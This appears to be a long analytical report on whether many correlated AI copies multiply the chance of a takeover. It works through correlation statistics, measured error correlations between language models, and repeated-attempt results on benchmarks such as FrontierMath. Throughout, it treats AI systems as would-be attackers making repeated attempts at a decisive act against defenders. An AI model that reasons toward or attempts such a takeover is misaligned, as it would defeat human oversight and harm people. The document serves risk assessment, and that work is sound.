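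Even 16 is the wrong number for a decisive act, because it matches only the average highest score. A decisive act depends on whether the highest score clears a bar, and correlation makes that score much less predictable. Its standard deviation is 0.86 for the 1,000 correlated draws and 0.54 for 16 independent ones, because the shared part Z raises or lowers all the correlated scores together. When Z happens to be high, many copies get close to the bar at once.

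At ρ = 0.7, 1,000 draws are equivalent to more independent draws when the bar is higher. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 clears a bar two standard deviations above the average is 40%, the same as for 22 independent draws. At three standard deviations it is 7.7%, equivalent to 59 draws; at four, 0.49%, equivalent to about 155; and at five, roughly 0.01%, equivalent to about 330. The correlation still helps the defender, since the chance for 1,000 independent draws with the bar at four would be 3.1%. But putting 1.4 draws into the formula gives 0.0045% for that bar, which is too low by a factor of about a hundred.

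With a normal distribution, the effective number of independent draws rises with the bar. When one copy clears a very high bar, another copy with correlation 0.7 usually doesn't, so the successes behave almost like separate events. With other distributions, the shared part may occasionally take a value large enough to carry every copy over the bar at once, and then successes stay bunched however high the bar is. Nobody knows which pattern would fit AI systems attempting a takeover.

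### The extremal index

Extreme-value theory has its own effective number, the extremal index θ (theta). It describes a long sequence of draws whose pattern of dependence stays the same throughout, such as a river's daily level. Suppose n draws clear a high bar τ times on average. If the draws are independent, the chance that none clears the bar approaches e^(−τ) as n grows and the bar rises to keep τ fixed. If the draws are dependent and the chance instead approaches e^(−θτ), then θ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the extremal index.

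As *Extremal Indices in the Series Scheme and their Applications* (2020) explains, the maximum of n such draws then grows like the maximum of θn independent ones, and high values come in clusters that average 1/θ in size. *Some variations on the extremal index* (2021) gives an example in which they typically come in threes, so that θ is 1/3. With τ = 1, the chance that at least one draw clears the bar is 63% for independent draws and 28% for these. (The cluster reading holds under broad assumptions, but not always, as *On limiting cluster size distributions for processes of exceedances for stationary sequences* (2010) notes.)

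The paper with the clusters of three also describes a way to measure them by cutting the sequence into blocks that are long but still short compared with the whole. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 copies one after another and cuts the record into 100 blocks. If 60 runs clear a high bar and fall in only 20 blocks, the average cluster is three runs and θ is about 1/3. The 10,000 runs then produce about the same maximum as 3,300 independent ones.

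Unlike the averages formula, θn has no ceiling, so doubling the number of draws doubles the effective number. The ordinary correlation doesn't determine θ. For example, suppose scores are normal, each draw has correlation 0.7 with the one before, and the correlation fades with distance. For averages, 1,000 such draws count as about 180 independent ones. But their extremal index, θ, is 1, so for high enough bars the dependence doesn't affect the maximum.

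The index suits copies that fall into many separate groups, each with its own operator or set of instructions. It doesn't suit correlation that comes from something every copy shares, such as the weights, because that correlation doesn't weaken along the sequence. For example, a gap in the base model's knowledge affects the last copy as much as the first.

### When each try only succeeds or fails

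The best-of-many argument is usually about successes and failures rather than scores, and the common model for these is the beta-binomial. The tries share a chance of success p, which comes from a beta distribution. This distribution covers values between 0 and 1, and its shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The average of p is α/(α + β), and the correlation between any two tries is 1/(α + β + 1).

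Take an average chance of 1%, a correlation of 0.1 and 100 tries.

1. The correlation requires α + β = 9, and the average then requires α = 0.09 and β = 8.91.
2. The first try fails with probability 8.91/9, which is 99%.
3. If it fails, p is probably on the low side, so the second try fails with probability 9.91/10, or 99.1%. The third then fails with probability 10.91/11, and the pattern continues up to 107.91/108 for the hundredth.
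4. The product of all 100 fractions is 0.795, so the chance of at least one success is about 20%.
5. To find the equivalent number of independent tries, solve 0.99^m = 0.795. The answer is about 23.

The chance would be 63% if the 100 tries were independent and 1% if they were identical. The formula for averages gives 100/10.9, or about nine independent tries, which would put the chance at 9%, less than half its actual value. The gap widens as the number of tries grows.

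| Number of tries | Chance of a success if independent | Chance at correlation 0.1 | Equivalent independent tries | Averages formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.8% | 7 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 63% | 20.5% | 23 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 35.0% | 43 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | practically certain | 47.1% | 63 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | practically certain | 65.0% | 105 | 10.0 |

Here p averages 1% but varies widely. Half the time it is below about one in 31,000, and it is above 1% only 17% of the time. Most of the danger comes from the unusual cases in which the shared conditions favour the copies. Correlation doesn't change the average number of successes in 100 tries, which is still one, but it bunches the successes together, so that when there are any, there are about five on average.

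For large numbers of tries, the chance that all of them fail shrinks in proportion to n^(−α). In this example α is so small that ten times as many tries cut that chance by only about a fifth. A similar pattern appears in tests of language models that measure pass@N, the share of tasks a model solves at least once in N tries. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) assumes that task difficulty follows a beta distribution, and derives an average failure rate that falls as a power of N. Its curves fit several models' results on hard coding and maths problems well.

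Developers could use the same mathematics to forecast the results of many tries from a few. An earlier method fitted a beta distribution to the share of tries that succeeded on each task, but didn't predict results for more tries than the data contained. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) extends it by averaging 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution, where k is the number of tries. In these tests p varies from one task to the next, so researchers can see the spread. A takeover is a single task, so the spread of p describes people's uncertainty about it, and no amount of data on that task can supply α and β in advance.

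### Shared blind spots

In the beta-binomial model p is always above zero, though often by very little, so enough tries will eventually succeed. A shared blind spot removes that guarantee. Suppose that, with probability b, the act is beyond every copy, and otherwise each try succeeds independently with chance p. Then

P(at least one success) = (1 − b) × [1 − (1 − p)^n].

The part in square brackets can't exceed 1, so the total can't exceed 1 − b. If there is a 70% chance that the base model lacks some piece of knowledge that every route to success requires, a billion copies have at most a 30% chance of succeeding. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* includes a factor that similarly limits pass@k, because real models don't solve everything even with unlimited tries.

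You can't tell from the pairwise correlation whether there is a blind spot. Suppose the act is impossible with probability 90.8%, and otherwise each try has a 10.9% chance of success. The average chance is still 1% and the correlation still 0.1, as in the earlier example. The probability of at least one success in ten tries is 6.3%, much as before. But it is 9.2% for a hundred tries and still 9.2% for a million, where the beta-binomial model gives 65%. So two sets of AI systems could look the same in a pairwise test even though one is about seven times as likely as the other to succeed at least once in a million tries.

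The averages formula comes close in this case, with nine independent tries giving 8.6% rather than 9.2%. This is because the formula roughly describes the most that correlation can reduce an attacker's chance of success. The chance of at least one success is never less than the square of the average number of successes divided by the average of the squared number. In the example the average number is 1. Correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, or 10.9, which makes the average square 11.8, so the chance is at least 8.5% for any pattern of dependence with the same average and correlation. A defender who relies on the averages formula is in effect assuming the pattern most favourable to the defence.

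If a shared blind spot may make the act strictly impossible for every copy, the chance of at least one success has a permanent ceiling. Uncertainty about p only delays near certainty, provided that every value p might take is above zero. Suppose p is equally likely to be 2% or 0.01%, so that its average is about 1%. The chance of at least one success is 43.9% after 100 tries and over 99.9% after 100,000. If the 0.01% is replaced with zero, so that there is an even chance of a blind spot, the chance after 100 tries is almost the same, at 43.4%, but after 100,000 it is still 50%. A low estimate of p is not evidence that the act may be strictly impossible.

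Uncertainty about p also reduces the total chance only if the unknown is common to all the draws. Suppose a separate coin toss for each of a thousand separately built systems decides whether its chance is 2% or zero. Each system then has an average chance of 1%, and because the systems are independent, the ordinary formula applies with p = 1% and gives a total of over 99.9%. If one coin toss decides for all of them, the total is 50%.

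When all the attempts share the same unknown, each failure is evidence about it. In the beta-binomial example, the next try's chance of success falls from 1% to 0.08% after a hundred failures, even if the defences are unchanged. If there is a 50% chance of a blind spot, and each try otherwise has a 2% chance of success, a hundred failures raise the probability of a blind spot to 88%. A defender should worry about the remaining 12%, because in those cases every new try still has a 2% chance of success.

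## How independent are real AI systems of one another?

The more strongly AI systems' errors are correlated, the fewer independent draws the systems provide. Researchers have mostly measured this correlation with exam-style questions. They give two systems the same questions, record a 1 for each wrong answer and a 0 for each right one, and correlate the two records. The correlation is usually between 0.5 and 0.85 for copies of one model, and between about 0.25 and 0.6 for models from different developers. Every model researchers have tried has also failed on some of the same problems, and comparing models two at a time can't show how many such problems there are.

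Differences in difficulty alone can produce a high correlation between errors. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) describes an imaginary model that solves easy problems 90% of the time and hard ones 10% of the time, with attempts independent given the problem's difficulty. If half the problems are hard, errors on two attempts at the same problem have a correlation of 0.64. This correlation still matters for the best-of-many argument, because nobody knows in advance how hard a decisive act is for a given base model.

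### Copies of one model

The correlation of 0.70 among copies, which Begin and colleagues put into the formula for averages, comes from markets of ten trading agents, all copies of Meta's small model Llama 3.1 8B. The agents traded on questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, with one true and one false answer to each question. They traded in turn and could see the market price, so they could have copied one another. But copies that answered alone were about as alike, with an average correlation of 0.68 across four small models, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for a model from the French company Mistral.

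The agents tended to be right or wrong together. A market of ten copies picked the true answer 68% of the time, compared with 70% for one copy working alone, and a market of forty did no better.

Begin and colleagues then looked for the cause of the similarity. They considered temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are, and preference training, which adjusts the model towards answers that people prefer. To isolate the effect of preference training, they compared versions of the same model saved before and after it.

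| Systems compared | Error correlation |
|---|---|
| Copies of Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 0.3 | 0.85 |
| The same at temperature 0.7 | 0.65 |
| The same at temperature 1.0 | 0.54 |
| The same at temperature 1.5 | 0.21 |
| Copies of Tulu 3 8B before preference training | 0.56 |
| Copies of Tulu 3 8B after preference training | 0.80 |
| Copies of Tulu 3 70B before preference training | 0.47 |
| Copies of Tulu 3 70B after preference training | 0.75 |
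| Models from different families | 0.40 |

Whoever runs the copies can make their attempts more varied by raising the temperature. Going from 0.3 to 1.0 barely reduced accuracy. At 1.5 the copies were much less alike, but their accuracy had dropped from 71% to 62%. Giving each of ten agents a different role, such as sceptic or domain expert, also made them less alike. The correlation between them fell from 0.60 to 0.44, with no loss of accuracy.

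The correlation rose after preference training in models from two research groups and at two sizes. The largest increase, from 0.18 to 0.64, is the least trustworthy, because the model was right only 54% of the time before that training. A model that is close to guessing makes scattered errors, so any training that makes its answers more consistent will raise the correlation.

These experiments used models far weaker than the best of 2026, and the largest had 70 billion adjustable numbers. Luck also affects every figure, because with two possible answers a copy that knows nothing is still right half the time. Begin and colleagues also concede that a test of popular misconceptions may exaggerate how alike models are, since models learn the same misconceptions from the same web pages. Still, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports a similar contrast with current models.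 Repeated answers from the best single model had an error correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 among six different models of similar accuracy.

### Models from different developers

The largest comparison of different models is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). It covers the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. It measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, which differs from the error correlation above.

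On the second leaderboard every question had three wrong options, so two models that both missed a question would give the same wrong answer a third of the time if they chose among those options at random. The average pair did so 60% of the time. On the first leaderboard, where most questions had nine wrong options, the average was 42% against an expected 13%, and every pair agreed more often than chance. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models. An obvious explanation is that they share a base model, in which case counting product names would overstate the number of distinct systems.

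Kim and colleagues also tested what predicts agreement between a pair of models. Models from the same company agreed more, as did models with the same architecture (the layout of the network). More accurate models also agreed more, even after controlling for company and architecture. On the second leaderboard, sharing a company added about 2 percentage points to a pair's agreement, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy added 5.5. If the pattern continues, the systems most capable of a decisive act will also be the most alike, whoever builds them. Chen also found a small effect of company. On a mixed set of questions, the error correlation was 0.53 between models from the same company and 0.46 between models from different companies. On a harder set, it was 0.40 and 0.38.

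In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, each firm used a model to rank 60 real résumés and interviewed the top quarter. If twenty firms had chosen at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview, since 0.75^20 is about 0.003. When each firm picked one of twenty different models, around 20% got none. Shared mistakes presumably don't explain the whole gap, because the firms were all filling the same job and some of those applicants would have deserved their rejections. Still, an applicant's twenty applications were far from independent.

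*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a higher correlation between models' errors, 0.77, but this figure means less than it seems to. Spiro asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 already decided events from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. The correlation rose only slightly, to 0.78, when Spiro dropped the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

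But every model's error is measured against the same outcome, so errors can correlate even when the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose that half the events happen, and that two forecasters choose numbers unrelated to the events or to each other, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The outcomes then have a variance of 0.25 and the forecasts one of 0.04, so the errors have a correlation of 0.25/0.29, or 0.86. Unrelated forecasts can therefore produce a higher error correlation than the three models did. Spiro cites earlier research that found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but the comparison is fair only if that research defined errors in the same way.

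### Problems that defeat every model

The best-of-many argument assumes that one success is enough, so the most important number is the all-fail rate, the share of problems that every system gets wrong. Chen measured it for 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from leading systems of mid-2026 such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to small open models. All 67 failed the same 17 (5.2%) of 330 competition mathematics problems from the MATH-500 benchmark. If each model had failed half the problems independently of the others, there would almost certainly be no problem that all 67 failed.

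Correlation explains part of the difference, and Chen calculated how much in three steps.

1. For each pair of models, count how often both are wrong.
2. Find the correlation between the two models' underlying scores that would produce that count, on the assumption that a model fails when a normally distributed score falls below a bar.
3. Simulate 67 scores with all those correlations at once, and count how often every score is below its bar.

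The simulation gave an all-fail rate of 2.3%, less than half the measured rate. The measured rate rests on only 17 cases, but even the lower end of its 95% interval (3.0% to 8.1%) is above the prediction. A mistake in the official answers would also make every correct model seem to fail, so a few such mistakes among the 17 would narrow the gap.

The second step is easy to get wrong, and Chen admits to doing so in an earlier version. Right-or-wrong records understate the correlation between the underlying scores. For the 67 models, the average correlation was 0.53 between records and 0.78 between scores. Using 0.53 as the score correlation gave a prediction of 0.16% and an apparent 32-fold gap that was mostly an artefact. The same conversion applies to copies. If a model is right about half the time, a correlation of 0.70 between records corresponds to about 0.89 between scores. The expected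 best score of 1,000 copies then equals that of about four independent draws, compared with 16 if the score correlation were 0.7.

Pairwise figures don't determine the all-fail rate, so even a correct conversion can't recover it. They can't reveal a shared blind spot either. An example with three systems, X, Y and Z, and two sets of four problems shows this.

| Problem | Systems that fail in set A | Systems that fail in set B |
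|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | X, Y and Z |
| 2 | X and Y | X |
| 3 | X and Z | Y |
| 4 | Y and Z | Z |

In both sets, each system fails on two of the four problems, and any two systems fail together on exactly one. Independent systems would also fail together on one problem in four, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But in set A the three systems never all fail on the same problem, while in set B they all fail on one of the four. Chen proves that for three or more systems, the pairwise figures do not determine how often all of them fail.

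Chen attributes the gap to a blind spot, a common cause that occasionally makes every model fail at once. Such a cause hardly shows when two models are compared, since a pair often fails together anyway, but it dominates in a large pool, where nothing else makes every model fail. The measurements fit this explanation. The prediction from pairwise correlations was right for pools of two models drawn at random, but at 67 models the true rate of joint failure was about 2.5 times a simplified version of the prediction.

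The pattern held outside mathematics, though on small samples. All 18 models that Chen tried failed on 5 of 63 hard programming problems (7.9%). On 130 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models answered each question correctly. Chen then removed the answer options from 79 of the science questions and had a panel of five AI judges mark the written answers. Every model failed on 10 of the 79 (12.7%). When there are only a few options, some model in a large pool will guess right, so numbers and luck can make up for ignorance. A lucky guess is much less likely with a written answer, and even less likely with a plan for a takeover.

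The best single model solved 83.6% of the mathematics problems, and 94.8% were solved by at least one of the 67 models. The other 66 together therefore solved about two thirds of the problems that the best one missed. In a smaller test, four automatic methods for choosing the right model for each question captured almost none of the possible gain. That is a serious limitation for a customer who wants one good answer. It would matter less if many AI systems all attempted a decisive act, because nobody would have to pick the one that will succeed beforehand.

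### Programs written to one specification

Engineers faced the same question decades before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and a majority vote decides each output. The method assumes that separately written programs fail on different inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

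Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs first had to pass 200 random tests each, with a different set for each program so that the screening wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

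Of the 27 programs, six never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed together. Knight and Leveson had suspected this would happen because people working alone still make the same mistakes in the hard parts of a problem. Advocates of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it.

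Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI programmers. They tested 69 combinations of five coding agents (programs that let a language model write, run and correct code), 23 models and three programming languages. Forty-eight combinations produced a program that passed the 200 tests. When these 48 programs were run on a million inputs, 27 never failed. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

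Twenty-one programs failed on at least one input. In 121 of the 210 possible pairs of these programs, both failed on exactly the same inputs, and most of those pairs came from different coding agents. The main cause was a geometry mistake. Two of the fifteen launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which for a long, flat triangle is much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the agent or the programming language didn't remove the mistake.

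Majority voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, and the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. Voting removed failures that occurred in only one program of a group, but not those the programs shared.

In both experiments some programs never failed, so at least one program was right on every input. The all-fail rate can therefore be zero even when programs fail together much more often than they would if their failures were independent. However, the task was within the programmers' ability and the screening had removed the weakest programs, so the experiments don't show what happens on a task that is beyond most of the systems that attempt it.

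### The dispute over baselines

The comparison of 429 with 115 assumes that a program is equally likely to fail on every input. If some inputs are harder than others, programs with no other connection will fail together more often than this assumption implies. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raise this objection to research on language models, including the paper by Kim and colleagues, which Nikhil Garg also co-wrote. They argue that researchers must decide how much agreement to expect before they can call it excessive, and that this choice can determine the result.

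A reanalysis of the two leaderboards used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each question a difficulty and each model an ability, and assumes that models answer independently once these are fixed. Any remaining correlation counts as excess. The models looked strongly correlated when question difficulty was left out of the calculation, but including it greatly reduced the excess, which became slightly negative for some pairs of models.

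In their second experiment, by contrast, Jo and colleagues found hardly any excess correlation when they analyzed only OpenAI's models, although those models probably share training data and design. Correlation among the OpenAI models appeared as they added other developers' models. The method estimates a question's difficulty from the models' own results, so if every model misses a question because of a shared gap, it treats the question as hard, and a group of similar models can look independent.

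Jo and colleagues also prove that any pattern of right and wrong answers, however strongly correlated, is consistent with systems that answer independently once enough hidden features of the questions are fixed. On the leaderboard with more varied models, part of the structure that remained followed the models' origins instead of question type, and they accept this as evidence of some real monoculture. They leave the matter open for the other leaderboard.

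One answer to the objection is a better baseline. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models on ten benchmarks, with five answers from each model to each question. For every pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were, and subtracted the agreement that this would produce. On a scale where 1 is the most excess possible, the remaining excess agreement averaged 0.17 among the pairs whose answers to unrelated, open-ended prompts had the most similar patterns of text, and 0.09 among the least similar pairs. The link between similar text and shared errors remained after they adjusted for the models' ability.

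The baseline addresses only part of the objection. It uses each model's overall error rate, so a question that is hard for all the models can still raise the excess. But shared difficulty doesn't easily explain why the excess is twice as large for pairs of models that write alike.

The best-of-many argument can use the all-fail rate without settling this dispute, because the rate measures only how often every model fails. If 67 models all miss a problem, 67 attempts have failed, whether the problem or the models are to blame. The rate still depends on which problems and models a researcher chooses, so the 5.2% figure describes only one benchmark and one pool of models. The cause does matter for predicting whether a new kind of system would help. A system with different training might solve a problem that the others miss because of a shared gap, but it would also fail a problem that is simply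 too hard.

### Coding agents

A decisive act would take a long series of actions, unlike an exam question, which takes one reply, and the system would have to notice and correct its own mistakes. Small differences between two copies could grow over those actions and make their results less alike. The longest tasks on which researchers have compared many attempts are repairs to real software, where an agent reads files, edits code and runs tests before an automatic check tests whether the repair works.

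Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, analysed 147,002 such attempts with four combinations of model and agent software. The intraclass correlation, which is the equivalent of error correlation for repeated attempts at the same tasks, ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. If an agent solves half of all tasks and the correlation is 0.8, then after one failed attempt, the next attempt at the same task has a 10% chance of success. The copies were not noticeably more independent on this longer work than on short questions.

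Attempts at the same task did sometimes end differently, and the difference was hard to predict. Srinivasan and colleagues trained a small model to read the first 20,000 tokens of an attempt (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and predict whether it would succeed. Given one successful and one failed attempt at the same task, the small model identified the successful one half the time, no better than chance. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) looked for cases in which the same model succeeded on some runs of a task and failed on others under identical conditions, and found 515 such pairings of model and task.

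Older models varied more from run to run. Shi and Assunção analysed records of two Llama models that had each tried 522 software problems at least four times. About 53% of the variation in results came from which problem was being tried, 42% from differences between runs, and only 4.6% from one model being better suited than the other to a particular problem. Those shares imply a correlation of a little under 0.6 between runs of the same model, and not much less between runs of different models. The weaker model was reliably better than the stronger on only about 15 of the 522 problems. Both models come from Meta, so they may be more alike than models from different developers would be.

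Shi and Assunção also examined seven newer models from several developers, each with one attempt at 500 problems. All seven failed on 64 of the problems (12.8%), and nearly half of all failures fell on those 64. The best single model solved 76.8% of the 500, and the seven together solved about ten percentage points more. To test whether the models' different strengths explained this gain, Shi and Assunção simulated models that differed only in overall ability, on problems that differed only in difficulty. The simulated models gained about as much, so extra attempts are enough to explain the improvement.

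A software repair is still a poor stand-in for a takeover. It takes far less time, nobody is trying to stop the agent, and the agent can test its repair before handing it in. These studies also measure only whether attempts succeed together, not whether copies would decide together to make an attempt, which affects how many attempts are made.

Independence is also hard to measure when success is rare. The agents in these studies succeed often enough for researchers to count joint successes. Butler and Finelli of NASA argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for programs that almost never fail, because the failures are too rare to observe. The same difficulty applies to acts that almost never succeed. If two systems each succeeded independently once in a million tries, testers would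 need about a trillion paired tries to see one joint success.

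## What have AI systems gained from repeated tries?

Repeated tries have let AI systems solve many problems they usually fail. The gains were largest on problems already within a system's range. On harder ones, each doubling of the number of tries added less than the one before, and in one case a newer model did better in one try than its predecessor did in 32. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where a computer can check thousands of answers, and from simulated attacks on computer networks, where one try is a long series of actions.

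### Ten thousand tries at the same problem

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had language models answer the same questions up to 10,000 times each and measured coverage, their name for pass@N. On 128 random problems from the MATH collection, Meta's small model Llama 3 8B solved 82.9% at least once in 100 tries and 98.4% in 10,000. The tiny Pythia-160M went from 0.27% in one try to 57% in 10,000. The researchers checked only the final answer, which in MATH is often a short number, so some of Pythia's successes were probably lucky guesses.

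Coverage rose smoothly with the number of tries. Brown and colleagues found that it often follows the formula c = exp(ak^b), where c is the coverage after k tries and a and b are negative constants for a given model and set of problems. As k grows, ak^b approaches zero and coverage climbs towards 100%. Near 100%, the share of problems still unsolved is about −ak^b, which falls as a power of k.

Within a family of models, the curves of coverage (the share of problems solved at least once) against the logarithm of the number of tries had nearly the same shape but were shifted sideways. A sideways shift on a logarithmic scale is multiplication by a constant, so using a better model had about the same effect as giving a weaker one a fixed multiple of the tries. The weaker model could even solve more problems with the same amount of computation, as Llama 3 8B always did on the MATH problems when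 compared with the 70B version, which is nearly nine times as large.

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any answer is right, which assumes somebody can tell which one it is. Brown and colleagues also tried picking a single answer automatically, by majority vote or with a second model trained to score answers. With these methods, going from 100 tries to 10,000 raised the share of correct answers from 40.5% to 41.4% at best.

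That limit wouldn't matter if 10,000 copies each carried out a plan. But if one AI drafts 10,000 plans and can carry out only one, it has to recognise the good plan beforehand, and the extra drafts may add very little.

### Why the average follows a power law

The smooth curve is odd, because the chance that k independent tries at a single problem all fail shrinks exponentially, as (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that one try succeeds. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked this on the Pythia models' answers to the 128 MATH problems. The chance that every try failed did fall exponentially on each problem, but its average over all the problems followed a power law.

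The difference arises because p varies widely between problems. Suppose a test has four equal-sized groups of problems, and a model's chance of solving a problem on each try is 10% in the first group, 1% in the second, 0.1% in the third and 0.01% in the fourth.

| Tries | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 2.8% |
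| 10 | 65% | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 19% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% | 43% |
| 1,000 | practically certain | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% | 68% |
| 10,000 | practically certain | practically certain | over 99.9% | 63% | 91% |

Each group goes from almost never solved to almost always solved as the number of tries grows by a few powers of ten. These jumps don't show in the average, which rises by about 25 points for each tenfold increase in tries after the first ten.

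After k tries, the problems still unsolved are mostly those whose chance of being solved on each try, p, is below about 1/k. If the share of problems with p below a small number ε shrinks in proportion to ε^b, the unsolved share shrinks in proportion to k^(−b), which is a power law. With b = 0.3, for example, ten times as many tries halve the number of unsolved problems. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a power law appears if and only if the distribution of p has this shape near zero. The beta distribution used earlier for correlated tries is one example, with b = α.

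A decisive act is one problem with one value of p, and nobody knows that value. On the average curve, ten times as many attempts add a modest and predictable amount to the chance of success, but for a single problem they might add almost nothing or a large amount, depending on p. In the table, the average chance after 100 tries is 43%, although no group of problems has that chance.

Using a benchmark's curve to express uncertainty about p would be hard to defend, because it treats the act as a problem drawn at random from the benchmark. People who build benchmarks choose problems with known answers, which removes many of the near-impossible ones, so a takeover could have a lower chance of success than the benchmark's problems, or no chance at all. Schaeffer and colleagues have a method that estimates the exponent b with 100 to 10,000 times less computation than the usual one, but it too needs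 results from many problems.

### GPT-5's 32 runs at FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested whether coverage keeps rising with more tries on much harder mathematics. Its FrontierMath benchmark consists of original problems whose answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so lucky guesses are not a concern. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 tried each of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3, the lower difficulty levels, 32 times.

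| Runs | Problems solved at least once | Share of 290 | Gain from the last doubling, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 29% | |
| 2 | 101 | 35% | 5.4 |
| 4 | 114 | 39% | 4.5 |
| 8 | 123 | 43% | 3.3 |
| 16 | 130 | 45% | 2.1 |
| 32 | 134 | 46% | 1.5 |

If GPT-5 had had an independent 29% chance of solving each problem on every run, it would have solved practically all of them within 32 runs. It solved 46%, which is what about 1.8 independent runs would achieve (1 − 0.71^1.8 ≈ 0.46).

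Each time the number of runs doubled, the gain shrank by about one percentage point. Epoch AI extrapolated this pattern and expected 64 runs to add another half a point and further runs to add nothing. It guessed that GPT-5 would stay below 50% however many times it tried, but couldn't rule out very slow growth without a limit.

As a check, Epoch AI drew ten problems at random from those that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 tries at each. All 1,000 tries failed. If GPT-5 had a 1% chance per try on each problem, every try would fail in only about one in 23,000 such experiments, but if its chance were 0.1%, every try would fail in 37% of them. This is strong evidence against chances of 1% and almost none against chances of 0.1%, which would still matter a great deal if a million copies were trying. Epoch AI makes a similar point with an imaginary problem of ten steps, each of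 which GPT-5 gets right half the time. It would need about 709 tries for an even chance of solving the problem.

Ten problems is also a small sample. Even if 100 more tries would have solved a quarter of the unsolved problems, a random ten would have included none of that quarter about 6% of the time.

Epoch AI had also meant to run GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, but a software bug left it at medium. In Epoch AI's standard set-up, GPT-5 scores 27% at high effort and 25% at medium, so the ceiling might be a few points higher than the test implied.

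Adding every other run Epoch AI had on file, from models by several developers, raised the share of problems solved at least once from 46% to 57% (165 problems).

| Set of runs | Number of runs | Solved at least once | Problems solved by no other set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | 16 | 49% | 14 |
| GPT-5 | 32 | 46% | 1 |
| Various models on Epoch AI's benchmarking hub | 52 | 37% | 7 |
| o4-mini | 20 | 33% | 1 |
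| Miscellaneous experiments | 6 | 33% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 | 29% | 2 |

Of the 165 problems, 140 had solutions in at least two of the six sets, so the models mostly succeeded on the same ones. The exception was ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that solved 14 problems no other set did. It was the only system that could search the web, and some FrontierMath problems depend on obscure published results. Here a different tool added more solved problems than dozens of further runs by similar systems.

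From these figures Epoch AI estimated that all the models together, with unlimited tries, would solve about 70% of the problems. It also allowed for errors in up to 10% of the problems, which left about 20% probably out of reach for the models of October 2025. The 70% estimate involves a good deal of guesswork, because most of the models had too few runs to extrapolate from.

### One run by a newer model

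GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, seven months after GPT-5. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, the Pro version scored 50% on Tiers 1 to 3 in a single run. That is higher than the 46% GPT-5 reached across 32 runs, and it matches Epoch AI's guess at the most GPT-5 could ever reach.

The comparison is imperfect because the Pro version spends more computation on each question than the standard one. It also seems to have had access to published papers, since it took a shortcut on one harder problem using a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about. The GPT-5 runs had no web search. OpenAI, which paid for FrontierMath, also has all 290 problems and the solutions to 237 of them. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52% on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% on the rest, but Epoch AI found the difference was not statistically significant.

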